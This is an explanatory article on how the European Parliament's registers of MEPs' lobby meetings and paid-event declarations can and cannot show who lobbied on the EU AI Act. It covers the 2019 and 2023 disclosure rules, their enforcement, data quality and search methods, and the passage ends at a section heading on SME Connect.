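# Members of the European Parliament's declarations of lobby meetings and paid events as evidence on AI Act lobbying

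## Which lobby meetings MEPs must publish, and since when

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text. Companies, trade associations and campaign groups lobbied on the law throughout. Much of this lobbying left no public trace, but some of it appears in the meetings register, the lobby meetings that Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) declare on the Parliament's website. Each entry links an MEP to an outside organisation on a given date, so the register is a main source on which interests had access to the people writing the Parliament's version of the law. Its value is limited because most MEPs did not have to declare their meetings for nearly all of the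 AI Act's passage.

EU rules use the term "interest representative" for a lobbyist, meaning anyone who tries to influence EU policy, whether a consumer group or a chipmaker. The Transparency Register is the EU's public list of interest representatives, and each organisation that signs up gets a number. Inside the Parliament, a committee gives each proposed law to a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's position. The other political groups name shadow rapporteurs, who follow the file and negotiate for their group. Two committees shared the AI Act, so it had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. Once the Parliament has a position, its negotiators enter trilogues, the closed talks where they settle the final wording with the Council and the Commission.

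### The rule of 2019

The Parliament first made publication compulsory by amending its Rules of Procedure on 31 January 2019. The amendment passed by 496 votes to 114, with 33 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament endorses rule on publication of meetings between MEPs and lobbyists*. The rule applied to MEPs with a leading part in a piece of legislation. EU Reporter's *Key MEPs to declare meetings with lobbyists* lists these as rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs. The Parliament's search page for declared meetings dates the obligation from July 2019, when the newly elected chamber first sat.

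The European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2024) shows the old wording beside the text that replaced it. Under the old wording, members in general "should" publish their scheduled meetings with interest representatives, while rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs "shall" publish them "for each report". A shadow rapporteur on the AI Act therefore had to list meetings about the AI Act, but not a meeting about some other law. An ordinary committee member did not have to publish a meeting with a software company, even if they then tabled the company's preferred amendment.

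The text had other gaps. It did not mention foreign diplomats or the assistants who take many meetings in an MEP's place. It mentioned only reports, although several committees besides the two in charge wrote opinions on the AI Act, and it left unclear whether the rapporteurs for those opinions had the same duty. The duty was in Rule 11 of the Rules of Procedure, which named no penalty for leaving a meeting out. The old penalty procedure dealt with breaches of the Code of Conduct, the integrity rules annexed to the Rules of Procedure, and the duty was not part of that Code.

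### The reform of 2023

The second rule came out of the bribery scandal known as Qatargate. In December 2022, Belgian investigators made public their suspicion that foreign states, including Qatar, had paid for influence in the Parliament. Agence Europe's *MEPs strengthen internal rules on transparency and integrity* describes the reform of 13 September 2023 as a response to the scandal. The European Parliament's *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability* (2023) reports that the reform passed by 505 votes to 93, with 52 abstentions, and traces it to a 14-point plan by the Parliament's President, Roberta Metsola. The changes took effect on 1 November 2023.

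MEPs adopted the new duty as Article 5a of the Code of Conduct. The same text is Article 7 in the European Parliament's (2023) consolidated Code for November, so older and newer commentary cite different numbers for the same rule. Its central sentence requires all MEPs to publish online "all scheduled meetings relating to parliamentary business" with two kinds of people. Meetings that fall outside this wording do not have to be published under the rule.

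*Scheduled* meetings are appointments in the diary, so the term leaves out chats in the corridor or at a reception, even when they are useful to the lobbyist. Porche (2025), in *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, an analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, calls this a major limitation and asks for a duty to publish informal meetings too. Compliance with such a duty would be hard to check, because informal conversations, unlike diary appointments, usually leave no record.

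The rule now covers meetings *relating to parliamentary business*, rather than those linked to a particular report. This is much wider because it includes meetings about laws the Commission has yet to propose and files on which the MEP has no official role. The MEP still makes the first judgment about whether a meeting qualifies, and can regard it as private or as party business.

The first kind of counterpart is an interest representative "falling within the scope" of the EU institutions' 2021 agreement on the Transparency Register. Scope depends on what an organisation does, so MEPs must declare meetings with an AI company that lobbies without registering. The agreement excludes member states' public authorities, so Article 7 does not require an MEP to declare a meeting with a French or German minister about a clause of the AI Act.

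The second kind is a representative of a public authority of a non-EU country, including an embassy. This category was added in response to Qatargate, although an MEP who takes a bribe is unlikely to declare the meeting. MEPs must now declare a scheduled meeting with the American mission about AI rules, for example, which not even rapporteurs had to do before November 2023.

The duty applies whether the MEP attends or an assistant attends on the MEP's behalf. The article does not mention advisers employed by the political groups, who do much of the detailed work on a technical law. A separate decision, the European Parliament's *Rules on conditionality and on the declaration and publication of meetings* (2025), covers Parliament's senior officials. The Bureau, which governs Parliament's internal matters, adopted it in May 2025.

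Article 7 also has two exceptions for confidentiality. MEPs must not publish a meeting if disclosure would endanger someone's life, physical integrity or liberty. They may withhold a meeting if there are "other compelling reasons" for confidentiality. The article does not define these reasons. In both cases MEPs must declare the meeting to the President, who either keeps the declaration confidential or orders delayed or anonymised publication.

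MEPs, including rapporteurs, can still choose to meet unregistered lobbyists. Under Article 7 they "should" meet only registered interest representatives, but this is advice, as it was under the old Rule 11. The same decision keeps a strict condition for intergroups, the cross-party groups that MEPs form around a theme. Lobbyists may take part in intergroup activities on the Parliament's premises only if they have registered.

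Since 2023, Parliament's Rules of Procedure have changed more than the duty to publish meetings. The July 2025 edition (European Parliament, 2025) keeps the Code as Annex I but renumbers the rule on penalties from 176 to 183. *June plenary session opening* (European Parliament, 2026) announces further rule changes, which concern plenary procedure. The clause on third-country authorities was still in use in June 2026, when Metsola invoked it against an MEP.

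### The rapporteur's list of outside input

A trade association can reach a rapporteur without a meeting, for example by emailing draft amendments. The 2023 reform therefore added a declaration of input, now Article 8 of the Code. Rapporteurs must annex to their report or opinion a list of the "entities or persons" who gave them input on its subject. Before the reform, this list was optional.

Unlike the meetings register, the list required by Article 8 includes written contributions, but only rapporteurs have to provide it. Shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate the same text, do not. The confidentiality exception for meetings also applies to the list, and Parliament has since exempted reports on MEPs' immunity, in the European Parliament's *Interpretations of Article 3(5), first subparagraph, and Article 8 of Annex I*. Rapporteurs must name who contributed, but need not disclose what the contributors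 proposed or whether they used it in the report. The requirement came too late for the AI Act, because the committees finished their report in the spring of 2023, when any such list was still voluntary.

### Enforcement

Article 7 applies the same procedure to missing or wrong entries as the Code sets out for MEPs' declarations of private interests. When the President receives information suggesting that a declaration is substantially incorrect or out of date, the President must ask the MEP for clarification. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the President must consult the Advisory Committee on the Conduct of Members, a panel of eight sitting MEPs whom the President appoints. If the committee finds that the declaration breaks the Code, it recommends that the President request a correction. The President then decides whether there was a breach and, if so, gives the MEP 15 calendar days to correct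 the declaration. Under this procedure, an MEP faces a penalty only for ignoring that request, however many meetings were missing, and can appeal the penalty internally.

If an MEP's failures to disclose are "systematic, severe or repetitive", the President must refer them to the Advisory Committee, which can hear the MEP and recommend a penalty straight away. The President again makes the final decision, after inviting the MEP to submit written observations.

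The lightest penalty is a reprimand. The heavier ones are a ban of up to a year on representing the Parliament in delegations and conferences, loss of the daily subsistence allowance for two to 60 days, and suspension from some or all parliamentary activities for two to 60 days, though a suspended MEP can still vote in plenary. Before the reform, the upper limit for both the allowance and the suspension was 30 days. The President can double these measures for a repeated breach and can also propose that the MEP lose an office in the Parliament. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *Enforcement set up by MEPs, for MEPs*, also written for Transparency International EU, describes the penalties as minimal and wants proportionate fines. That account leaves out the possible loss of office, which would be more than a minimal penalty for a committee chair. The criticism is stronger on financial penalties.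 German members of parliament who fail to report required information can be fined up to half a year's salary, according to Soler's *From Brussels to Berlin*, a comparison for Euronews.

Detecting breaches, which has to happen before any penalty, is the weaker part of the system. Since 2023 the Advisory Committee has had a duty to monitor compliance proactively, and outsiders may "signal" a suspected breach to it directly. But the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, told Metsola in the letter *Complaint 2299 2023 MIK* (2025) that the public had no guidance on how to send such a signal. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov reports that Transparency International EU complained to the committee in February and December 2025 about two MEPs' alleged conflicts of interest, and had heard nothing by February 2026. Those complaints did not concern unpublished meetings, but complaints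 about meetings would go to the same eight-member committee.

Outside supervision is not yet in place either. The EU institutions agreed in 2024 to set up a common ethics body, but as of November 2026 it had not held its first meeting, according to *The EU Ethics Body is the next victim of Europe's New Right* (Alemanno, 2026). This opinion piece blames the Parliament's right-wing groups for the delay.

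Porche wrote in June 2025 that there were "no discernible consequences" for MEPs who do not declare their meetings. Porche believed this group included most of the 88 MEPs who had not published a single meeting. Neither Porche nor Engelbrecht-Bogdanov names an MEP whom the President has punished for an unpublished lobby meeting. Both are critics with every reason to mention such a case, so the omission is decent evidence that penalties are rare, though it doesn't prove that there has never been one.

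The nearest public case concerns contacts with a foreign state. The Kyiv Independent's *European Parliament to scrutinize its most pro-Russian member* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Metsola asked the Advisory Committee to examine Fernand Kartheiser of Luxembourg, partly because he was suspected of not publishing meetings with Russian officials. In her letter, Metsola counted four videoconferences as well as four in-person meetings. The Russian state outlet Vesti.ru, relaying the *Berliner Zeitung*, reports in *Европарламент проверяет двух депутатов из-за встреч с гражданами России* that by November the review also covered the German MEP Thomas Geisel, and that Kartheiser calls the contacts purely informal. If the committee accepts that an arranged video call can be informal and therefore exempt from the duty to publish, the same argument could exempt lobbyists' calls.

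### The rules against the AI Act's calendar

| Date | Event | MEPs with a duty to publish lobby meetings |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | First meeting rule takes effect | Rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs, for each report |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | The same |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position | The same |
| 1 November 2023 | Extended rule takes effect | All MEPs |
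| 8 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political deal | All MEPs |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text | All MEPs |

The AI Act took 961 days to go from proposal to deal, and the general duty to publish lobby meetings applied for only the last 37. By then the Parliament had settled its position and spent four and a half months negotiating on it. Important issues were still open because the hardest disputes went to the final round, but MEPs outside the negotiating team had few ways left to change the text.

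The earlier rule covered the MEPs who mattered most to the AI Act. Benifei, Tudorache, their shadow rapporteurs and the two committee chairs had to publish their meetings on the Act from the first day, so a study limited to them relies on mandatory disclosure, although there was no penalty for failing to publish. Even including their counterparts in every committee that wrote an opinion, the rule covered only a few dozen of the 705 MEPs.

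Ordinary MEPs did not have to publish their lobby meetings before November 2023, so an empty page from before then is not evidence that they met no lobbyists. Those who published meetings did so voluntarily, and they may have met different people than their colleagues did. A rise in entries after that date is also not evidence that lobbying increased. Porche found 314% more published meetings in the first year of the Parliament elected in 2024 than in a similar period of the previous Parliament, and attributes the increase largely to the change in the rules.

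## How declared meetings become data, and what is missing

An MEP's office makes a declaration by filling in an online form, and most analysts see it as one row in a table of tens of thousands. How much they can learn from that row about AI Act lobbying depends on how carefully the office filled in the form and which parts of the form are included in the table.

### The fields of an entry

The Hungarian MEP Zoltán Tarr has a fairly complete entry on the European Parliament's search page for declared meetings. Its subject is "AgoraEU", a proposed funding programme for culture, media and civil society. Tarr's office gave the place as the Parliament in Brussels and the capacity as shadow rapporteur, and added the label "Staff meeting", which is used when assistants take a meeting. It also entered the culture committee's code and the proposed law's number, 2025/0550(COD). The Legislative Observatory,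 Parliament's database of legislative files, also lists declared meetings under each law, and the number makes that link possible.

In January 2026, only Tarr's entry among the ten on that results page had a procedure number. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian MEP, had described a meeting only as "Digital", which could refer to the AI Act or to a dozen other laws. Other subjects were in Danish, French and German. Ten entries are too few to generalise from, but they show that an office can declare a meeting without identifying the law discussed.

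| Field | How the office fills it in | In the downloadable table? |
|---|---|---|
| MEP | Name | Yes |
| Date | Day of the meeting | Yes |
| Place | Free text, such as "Brussels" or "Réunion virtuelle" | No |
| Capacity | Member, rapporteur, shadow rapporteur or committee chair, sometimes with the staff label | Yes |
| Subject | Free text in any language | Yes |
| Organisation met | Name from the Transparency Register, or free text | Yes |
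| Register number | Blank if the organisation is unregistered or the office left the number out | Yes |
| Procedure number | Often blank | Yes |
| Committee | Sometimes blank | No |

Even a completed field can be hard to interpret. Euronews (2025) counted 66 declared meetings with Amazon between June 2024 and June 2025, mostly about digital matters such as the AI Act. MEPs listed 19 as taking place in the Parliament, although Amazon's lobbyists had lost their access badges. Euronews suggested that consultants had attended for Amazon, or that the meetings were online and the MEPs had not recorded them as such.

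### The search, the export and the copies

The central search displays at most 10,000 results. Users can download results as a spreadsheet file (CSV), but each query returns no more than 1,000 rows, according to *Methodology & caveats* (2026). These are the technical notes of MEP of the Week, an open-source website that ranks MEPs by their declarations. The site's program requests meetings for short periods and halves any period with too many results. By 8 June 2026 it had collected 65,238 meetings for the current term, which takes at least 66 queries.

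Parliament also has an Open Data Portal, launched in 2023 according to data.europa.eu's *European Parliament*, a page in the EU's catalogue of public data. The European Parliament's specification for programmers lists ten categories of data on the portal, including MEPs, parliamentary bodies, procedures and speeches, but none for lobby meetings. The "EP Meetings" category covers plenary sessions and their daily sittings, according to the European Parliament's *Meetings dataset (API) description* (2022). Researchers can still use the portal to find out which MEPs were rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs on a law, then look for those names in the meeting export.

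Independent projects were copying the meetings long before the portal existed. One of them, Parltrack, collects Parliament's data automatically. Its *Response to EP inquiry* (2020) is a letter from Stefan Marsiske to a Parliament official who had asked how the project used that data. Marsiske explained that Parltrack's software extracts the meetings from the code of Parliament's web pages. Such software can fail whenever Parliament redesigns a page, so he asked for stable addresses. He also asked Parliament to publish lobby meetings, including those of assistants, as open data with unambiguous lobby register numbers. Parltrack promised to shut down if Parliament met all its requests.

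Integrity Watch EU, the search site of Transparency International EU, copies the meetings from MEPs' individual pages every day. Its *Parliament meetings* table shows the date, MEP, political group, country, committee, role, subject and lobbyists, with separate views for the 2019–2024 and 2024–2029 terms. The table has no procedure number or register number, so a user looking for meetings on the AI Act has to search for words in the subject. Integrity Watch links each European Commission meeting to the lobbyist's entry in the Transparency Register, with its budget and category, but does not do this for Parliament meetings. The site's stated reason is a lack of integration on the Parliament's side.

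Tools count Tarr's meeting differently. MEP of the Week puts meetings held by staff under "other" when it breaks down an MEP's total by role, even if the MEP is a shadow rapporteur. The *MEP Stakeholder Outreach Index*, a ranking by the Brussels consultancy EU Matrix, gives a staff meeting 80% of the normal score. Offices also differ in how they use the staff label, which appears on 70% of the meetings of Christian Ehler, the top-ranked MEP, and 1% of those of Michael Bloss, who is twelfth.

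### Finding the AI Act meetings

The AI Act's procedure number is 2021/0106(COD), made up of the year, a serial number and a code for the ordinary legislative procedure. A search for this number should return few false matches, because an MEP has little reason to attach the wrong law's number to a meeting.

Parliament changed the format in which it collects meeting data in March 2022, and according to its search page, a search by procedure number or title will not usually find earlier meetings. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so this gap covers almost all of the first year after the proposal, or about two-fifths of the time Parliament took to reach its negotiating position. A monthly chart of the results would show lobbying rising sharply in spring 2022 even if it had not.

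Parliament recommends a free-text search in such cases. "AI Act" and "artificial intelligence" are the obvious terms, but MEPs can write in any of the EU's 24 official languages. A reasonable list would include "künstliche Intelligenz" and "KI-Verordnung" for German, "intelligence artificielle" for French, "intelligenza artificiale" for Italian and "tekoäly" for Finnish. Some languages change word endings, as in Polish "sztuczna inteligencja" and "sztucznej inteligencji", so it is safer to search for the part the forms share.

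Searching for abbreviations produces false matches. In a downloaded table, a search for "AI" also finds "Ukraine" and "Taiwan", and a search for "IA", the French and Italian abbreviation, finds "social". Restricting the search to whole words removes these but still leaves meetings about AI that did not concern the AI Act, such as any about the proposed directive on AI liability, which Parliament was also working on. The Amazon meetings that Euronews counted took place after Parliament had approved the Act, so they may concern how to apply it but cannot be evidence of who shaped the original text.

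Missed entries are harder to fix. A search for "AI" will not find entries described only as "Digital", "exchange of views" or "meeting with Microsoft", or those that name only one disputed subject, such as facial recognition. For the few dozen MEPs with a formal role on the AI Act, the best remedy is to read every entry from April 2021 to March 2024. The analyst then has to decide whether to count unexplained meetings with technology companies. Either choice distorts the total, so a careful study would publish it with and without these meetings.

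### What the records leave out

No search can find a contact that the MEP never entered, such as an unscheduled conversation in a corridor or café. Transparency International EU's *MEP lobby brief 2022* (2022) reported that around 7,000 people had lobby accreditation to the Parliament that October, or about ten for every MEP. The number of unscheduled conversations they had with MEPs is unknown.

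In June 2025, 88 MEPs, about 12% of the chamber, had no declared meetings. Porche found that every member of the Greens had published meetings, while nearly 40% of non-attached MEPs and members of the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group had not.

Publication was much patchier while Parliament was working on the AI Act. Just over half of MEPs had used the system between June 2019 and July 2022, according to *Transparency International EU finds patchy publication of lobby meetings among MEPs* (Pearson, 2022). All of Luxembourg's MEPs had used it, compared with 10% of Greece's. Most of the MEPs who had not used it had no duty to publish.

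There is less evidence on MEPs who did have to declare meetings. *MEPs have published over 8,000 lobby meetings* (Kergueno, 2020) found that 16 of the 22 committee chairs had published meetings linked to reports in the first year. Kergueno could not tell whether the other six had held no such meetings or had failed to declare them, and noted that there was no central list of the MEPs the rule covered. MEP of the Week now uses the Open Data Portal to build such a list for shadow rapporteurs, and calculates the share of their files with at least one declared meeting. It gives this measure lower confidence because entries without a procedure number cannot be matched to a file, and some MEPs may have met nobody.

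A long list of declarations may also be incomplete. Fernand Kartheiser, the MEP under examination over his Russian contacts, had declared 216 meetings by February 2026, compared with an average of 40 for non-attached MEPs, according to EU Matrix's data.

MEPs often declare vague meeting subjects. Porche found that "exchange of views" was among the most frequent, followed by "exchange" in several languages. Such an entry still shows that an organisation had access, but researchers can't link it to the AI Act unless the MEP added the procedure number.

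Inconsistent organisation names can distort rankings of lobbyists. For about half of the meetings in Porche's data, MEPs typed the name as free text instead of linking it to the Transparency Register. In 2020 Kergueno found one business association under eight different names, some with typing errors. Unless someone merges these by hand, the association is counted as eight lobbyists with fewer meetings each. Merging also requires judgment, as when Euronews included ten meetings with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, in the company's total. Free text also makes unregistered lobbyists harder to identify, because an entry without a register number may refer to an unregistered company, a foreign embassy that does not have to register, or a registered organisation whose number the MEP's office omitted.

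Entries can also appear late or change. Under the old rule, according to Transparency International EU's *Explanatory on methodology and disclaimer*, MEPs had to publish a meeting before the committee vote on the report, or before the plenary vote if the meeting came after the committee stage. For a meeting held just before a vote, they had until the end of the following week. The committees voted on the AI Act in the spring of 2023, so a shadow rapporteur who met a company in the autumn of 2021 could wait about a year and a half to declare the meeting. Transparency International EU collected its 2022 data on 12 September 2022, when many AI Act meetings did not yet have to be declared.

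The organisation's figures suggest that many meetings were published late. It had counted 8,310 meetings by 19 June 2020, near the end of the first year, but its 2022 analysis gave 9,700 for that year. Meetings in the few remaining days are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

MEPs can also edit or delete old entries, so a study should give the date its data was downloaded. Older copies of the data may preserve entries that have since been changed or removed. Parltrack's *How to Scrape a Parliament?* describes a log of changes to MEPs' activity records, and the same technique would reveal changes to meeting entries.

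Finally, the register has no minutes. It can show that a company met a shadow rapporteur about the AI Act, but not which article they discussed or what the company wanted. Since December 2024, the Commission has required more than 1,400 of its officials to publish minutes of their meetings (Kergueno, 2026, *Who really has the EU's ear*), though EU Matrix describes these minutes as brief.

A request under the EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001, will not normally produce the missing information. The law covers documents that an institution holds. Under Parliament's Rules of Procedure, a document written by an individual MEP counts as a Parliament document only if the MEP has formally tabled it. An MEP's private notes of a lobby meeting therefore fall outside the law, although the MEP can choose to release them.

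### What the totals measure

Transparency International EU has counted declared meetings since the first rule took effect.

| Period | Declared meetings | MEPs who had published any | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to June 2020 | 8,310 | 259 of 704 | Kergueno |
| June 2019 to July 2022 | More than 28,000 | Just over half | Pearson |
| Whole 2019–2024 term | 64,151 | Not given | Kergueno |
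| Mid-2024 to June 2025 | More than 30,000 | All but 88 | Porche |
| June 2024 to 27 April 2026 | 63,518 | Not given | Kergueno |

MEPs have declared almost as many meetings in under two years as in the previous five, a monthly rate about 2.7 times as high. Kergueno, like Porche, attributes the increase to the wider duty to publish. The Transparency Register also gained 4,112 organisations in 2025, compared with hundreds a year for most of the past decade. Kergueno attributes this largely to new rules that require registration for some kinds of access.

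Lobbying may have increased as well. A fair test would compare only MEPs who had to publish in both terms, such as rapporteurs on laws of similar importance, but these totals also include other MEPs.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between countries and parties. EU Matrix found an average of 290 declared meetings per Finnish MEP and 27 per Greek MEP. Greens averaged 158, and members of the right-wing Patriots for Europe group 29. EU Matrix suggests that lobbyists concentrate on the groups most likely to shape laws and hesitate to approach the Patriots. The other possible explanation is under-declaration, which Porche suspects among MEPs with no entries. Both could be right, and the register alone doesn't show how much each contributes. *Replication data for Legislative transparency in the European Parliament* (Font and Pérez-Durán, 2024) combines data on meetings with the characteristics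 of MEPs, their parties and their countries. The accompanying article treats disclosure itself as a subject of study, which is the safer approach.

Totals from different trackers may count different things. EU Matrix turned almost 54,000 declarations into 62,049 pairs, each made up of one MEP and one organisation, so an MEP's meeting with three companies counts as three pairs. Pairs are a sensible unit for measuring access, but their total should not be compared with a count of meetings.

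### Entry records and the managers' register

The declarations can be tested against records that MEPs do not write, such as records of accredited lobbyists entering the Parliament's buildings. Manickawasagar (2026), in *62,684 entries a year*, an analysis for the climate campaign group Reclaim Finance, used these entry records for August 2025 to July 2026. Lobbyists entered 62,684 times and outnumbered MEPs on one day in ten.

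Private interests made at least 62% of the visits and had 67% of the declared meetings with MEPs, while NGOs made 26% of the visits and had 22% of the meetings. The two sources therefore give a similar picture of who has access. If MEPs were hiding meetings with companies much more often than meetings with NGOs, companies would probably have a smaller share of the declared meetings than of the visits, but their share is slightly larger. This is only weak evidence, because visitors don't necessarily meet an MEP and many meetings take place online or elsewhere.

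In a Reclaim Finance study of 16 weeks in late 2025, more than 60% of visits by fossil fuel lobbyists had no link to a declared meeting. The Good Lobby, which campaigns for fairer lobbying, summarises the study in *The fossil fuel lobby machines playbook* and takes this finding as a sign that much influence is informal.

That may be so, but a lobbyist can also enter to attend a hearing or to see a political group's adviser, whose meetings need not appear in the register. Misspelt names could also make a declared meeting look undeclared. The 60% is therefore better read as an upper limit on undeclared meetings with MEPs during those visits than as an estimate. Both studies also cover a period after the AI Act passed, and the matching concerns oil and gas, not technology.

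The second comparison is with a separate register for Parliament's managers, from the Secretary-General down to team leaders. The European Parliament (2025) decision that created it has required managers to declare meetings with lobbyists and foreign authorities within 30 days since 1 September 2025. Managers can normally meet only registered lobbyists. The decision also defines a scheduled meeting as one arranged in advance, "in person or remotely". This definition includes scheduled video calls, but it does not apply to MEPs.

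The managers' register had only 131 entries in April 2026. Half of the 20 on the European Parliament's first results page were courtesy calls, mainly with diplomats. Two mentioned AI. One was with a Finnish computing centre about research and digital tools, and the other was with India's mission to the EU about an AI summit. Neither is evidence of lobbying on the AI Act, and the register began too late to cover the negotiations. It also cannot confirm an MEP's declarations, because it covers different people. Its main promise is a clause that lets each political group choose to adopt the same rules, which could make its advisers' meetings public.

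## Declarations of events paid for by others

MEPs must also declare events for which someone else paid their travel, accommodation or subsistence (mainly meals). This rule applied to every MEP throughout the AI Act negotiations, whereas most MEPs did not have to declare lobby meetings until November 2023. If a software company flew an ordinary committee member to a conference in 2022, the trip should be on the public record, even if a meeting between them in Brussels is not.

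The duty to declare paid events accompanies an exception to Parliament's rule on gifts. MEPs must refuse any gift or similar benefit unless it is a courtesy worth less than about €150. They may accept a more valuable gift when they officially represent Parliament, but must hand it over to the President. Travel, accommodation and subsistence do not count as gifts if the MEP is attending an event by invitation, according to the European Parliament's *EP Rules of Procedure*, a summary of the original Code of Conduct. This exception has no upper limit, so a company can pay for an MEP's business-class flight to California and several nights in a hotel, provided that the MEP attends an event there as part of their duties and declares it.

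### The Bureau's measures of 2013

The original Code left the Bureau to decide how much MEPs had to disclose about these trips. In May 2012 the Bureau rejected full disclosure, overriding the advice of Parliament's ethics committee, according to the Greens/EFA press release *European Parliament transparency* (2012). But on 15 April 2013 it adopted a duty to disclose, which took effect that July and is set out in the European Parliament's *Implementing Measures for the Code of Conduct for Members* (2013).

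Under the 2013 measures, an MEP must declare an event, regardless of its host or subject, if a third party pays for or reimburses the MEP's travel, accommodation or subsistence. An MEP who travels to a company's conference at their own expense has nothing to declare. MEPs also do not have to declare an event if the only benefit is a meal, an entrance ticket or something similar worth less than €150, or if Parliament's leadership has authorised the trip as an official delegation.

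The measures also exempt some payers altogether. The Bureau reasoned that a payer representing "a public or similar interest" poses, in principle, no risk of undue influence.

| Exempt payer | Limit on the exemption |
|---|---|
| EU institutions, bodies and agencies | None |
| Recognised international organisations, such as the United Nations | None |
| National, regional and local authorities in the EU | Does not apply when they act for a public undertaking, such as an energy or transport company |
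| Political parties and foundations | Does not apply to organisations they create or support that lobby |
| Trade unions and employers' associations | Applies only to their role under the EU treaties in talks between employers and workers |
| Churches and religious communities | Does not apply to their offices for dealing with the EU institutions |

Technology companies, their trade associations, universities, independent think tanks and governments outside the EU are not on the list of exemptions. The exemption for employers' associations is the most likely to cause disputes over the AI Act. BusinessEurope, for example, takes part in the official talks between employers and workers, but it also lobbied against broad rules for general-purpose AI (systems that can serve many different uses). A trip it paid for to discuss those rules would be hard to describe as part of its treaty role.

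MEPs have until the last day of the month after the event to submit the form. This deadline is much stricter than the old one for meetings, which depended on the date of a vote, but declarations can still come too late to inform a debate. For example, an MEP whose trip ended in early May 2023 had until 30 June to declare it, but Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June.

The measures required Parliament's staff to query forms containing plainly wrong, flippant or illegible information, but included no check for trips that MEPs had failed to declare.

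### What changed in 2023

The European Parliament said the 2023 reform strengthened the rules on declaring travel and subsistence costs. The reworded Code covers costs that a third party pays "in full or in part" and requires MEPs to declare their attendance at events to the President. In practice, neither point was new, because the 2013 measures already required a declaration and MEPs already had to state whether the payer had covered all or part of the cost.

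The main gain is that the disclosure duty is now in the Code itself, so the Bureau can set the details but cannot abolish the duty without a vote of the whole Parliament. The old Code only required the Bureau to write rules on transparency, which allowed the Bureau to vote against full disclosure in 2012.

In February 2023, MEPs voted by 401 to 3, with 133 abstentions, for a resolution that called for prior approval of trips paid for by non-EU countries, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Following up on measures requested by Parliament* (2023). The article on gifts and travel that they adopted that September requires only a declaration.

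The Bureau has since repealed the 2013 measures. Recent trips therefore fall under the later text, whose exemptions may differ from those in the table.

### The form and how to search it

Paul Tang, a Dutch Social Democrat, filed one of the few event declarations with an obvious link to technology. In *Declaration of Members' Attendance Pursuant to an Invitation at Events*, Tang (2024) reported a trip to Washington and Austin from 18 to 22 March 2024. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, paid for business-class flights and six hotel nights but no meals. Tang signed the form on 11 April, before the 30 April deadline. The form still cited the Bureau's 2013 decision and the Code's old title, which the reform had replaced more than five months earlier.

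The form has fields for the payer's name and address, the type and class of travel, the hotels, the number of nights, and the dates and place of the event. It has no field for the cost. An MEP also does not have to name the payer's own funders, so if a company finances a think tank that then pays for a trip, the MEP only has to name the think tank.

The 2013 measures also require the programme of the event, which could show who spoke and on what. If no programme is available, the MEP can describe the event instead. Tang's description, "Trantatlantic Tech Exchange", does not show whether anyone discussed AI. Because of the typing error, a search for "transatlantic" would also miss the form.

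Parliament publishes each declaration as a separate PDF on the MEP's own page. The European Parliament's *Declarations Anna Cavazzini*, the page of an MEP who chaired one of the two committees in charge of the AI Act, lists event declarations under their own heading, among forms about conflicts of interest and appropriate behaviour. The link labels contain little detail, so readers have to open the files to learn what an event was and who paid. For example, *Financial Interests Declaration*, the Danish former MEP Karen Melchior's copy of her list on her own website, has an entry labelled only "Event – 04-05-2023", with one enclosure.

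A researcher therefore cannot look up these trips by procedure number, as they can for meetings. Integrity Watch collects the forms twice a month, which makes them easier to count, but a search for AI will not find forms that do not mention it.

### A rush of late declarations

The most detailed study of these forms, Kergueno's *The Freebie Files* (2023), followed the Qatargate scandal. Kergueno counted 321 declarations in the first three and a half years of the 2019–2024 term. MEPs submitted 103 of them (32%) in the two months after the scandal broke in December 2022, or about 50 a month, compared with about five a month before.

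The return of travel after the pandemic cannot explain most of the jump, because 67% of the new forms were late and so concerned older trips. According to Transparency International EU's *Methodology and Disclaimer*, the study identified late forms by comparing the last day of the event with the submission date, both given on the form, and applying the Bureau's deadline.

Kergueno concluded that at least 53 MEPs had broken the Code, and noted that others might still have undeclared trips, so the true number could well be higher. It could also be lower, because some MEPs later withdrew forms on the grounds that no third party had paid for anything, and an MEP who files an unnecessary form late has not broken the rule.

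As with meetings, an MEP with a long list may declare carefully as much as have close contact with lobbyists. Three MEPs, Reinhard Bütikofer, Radosław Sikorski and Katarina Barley, accounted for 49 of the 321 forms and filed most of them before the scandal.

Kergueno sorted the trips by country but not by subject, so the study gives no figure for trips about technology. Germany was the most common destination with 41 trips, followed by Israel with 30 and India with 23. Kergueno proposed banning paid travel altogether and having MEPs or Parliament cover the cost of outside events.

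### A sponsored summit

Even if MEPs complied perfectly, their declarations would leave out many events at which companies reach them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, gives an example in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023). In April 2022, the news organisation Politico held an "AI & Tech" summit sponsored by Google. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's two rapporteurs, and Axel Voss, a shadow rapporteur, both appeared at it.

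So did Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, who argued that general-purpose models should not have to meet the rules the EU was planning for high-risk AI. Google wanted the duties to fall on companies that adapt such a model for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, and not on the company that built it. This was one of the main disputes over the Act. MEPs had until June 2022 to table amendments.

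Google's sponsorship did not require Benifei or Voss to declare anything. They would have had to file a form only if someone had paid for their travel, accommodation or subsistence, and Schyns does not report that anyone did. An MEP who speaks at an event in Brussels, where Parliament does much of its work, often has no such costs. If Politico had paid for a train ticket, the form would have named Politico, even if the money came from Google's sponsorship.

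The summit might not appear in the meetings register either, because sharing a conference programme with a Google executive is not obviously a scheduled meeting. A researcher who relied only on MEPs' declarations could miss the summit entirely, even though Croak spoke in public and anyone could learn who had sponsored the event.

### The dispute over SME Connect

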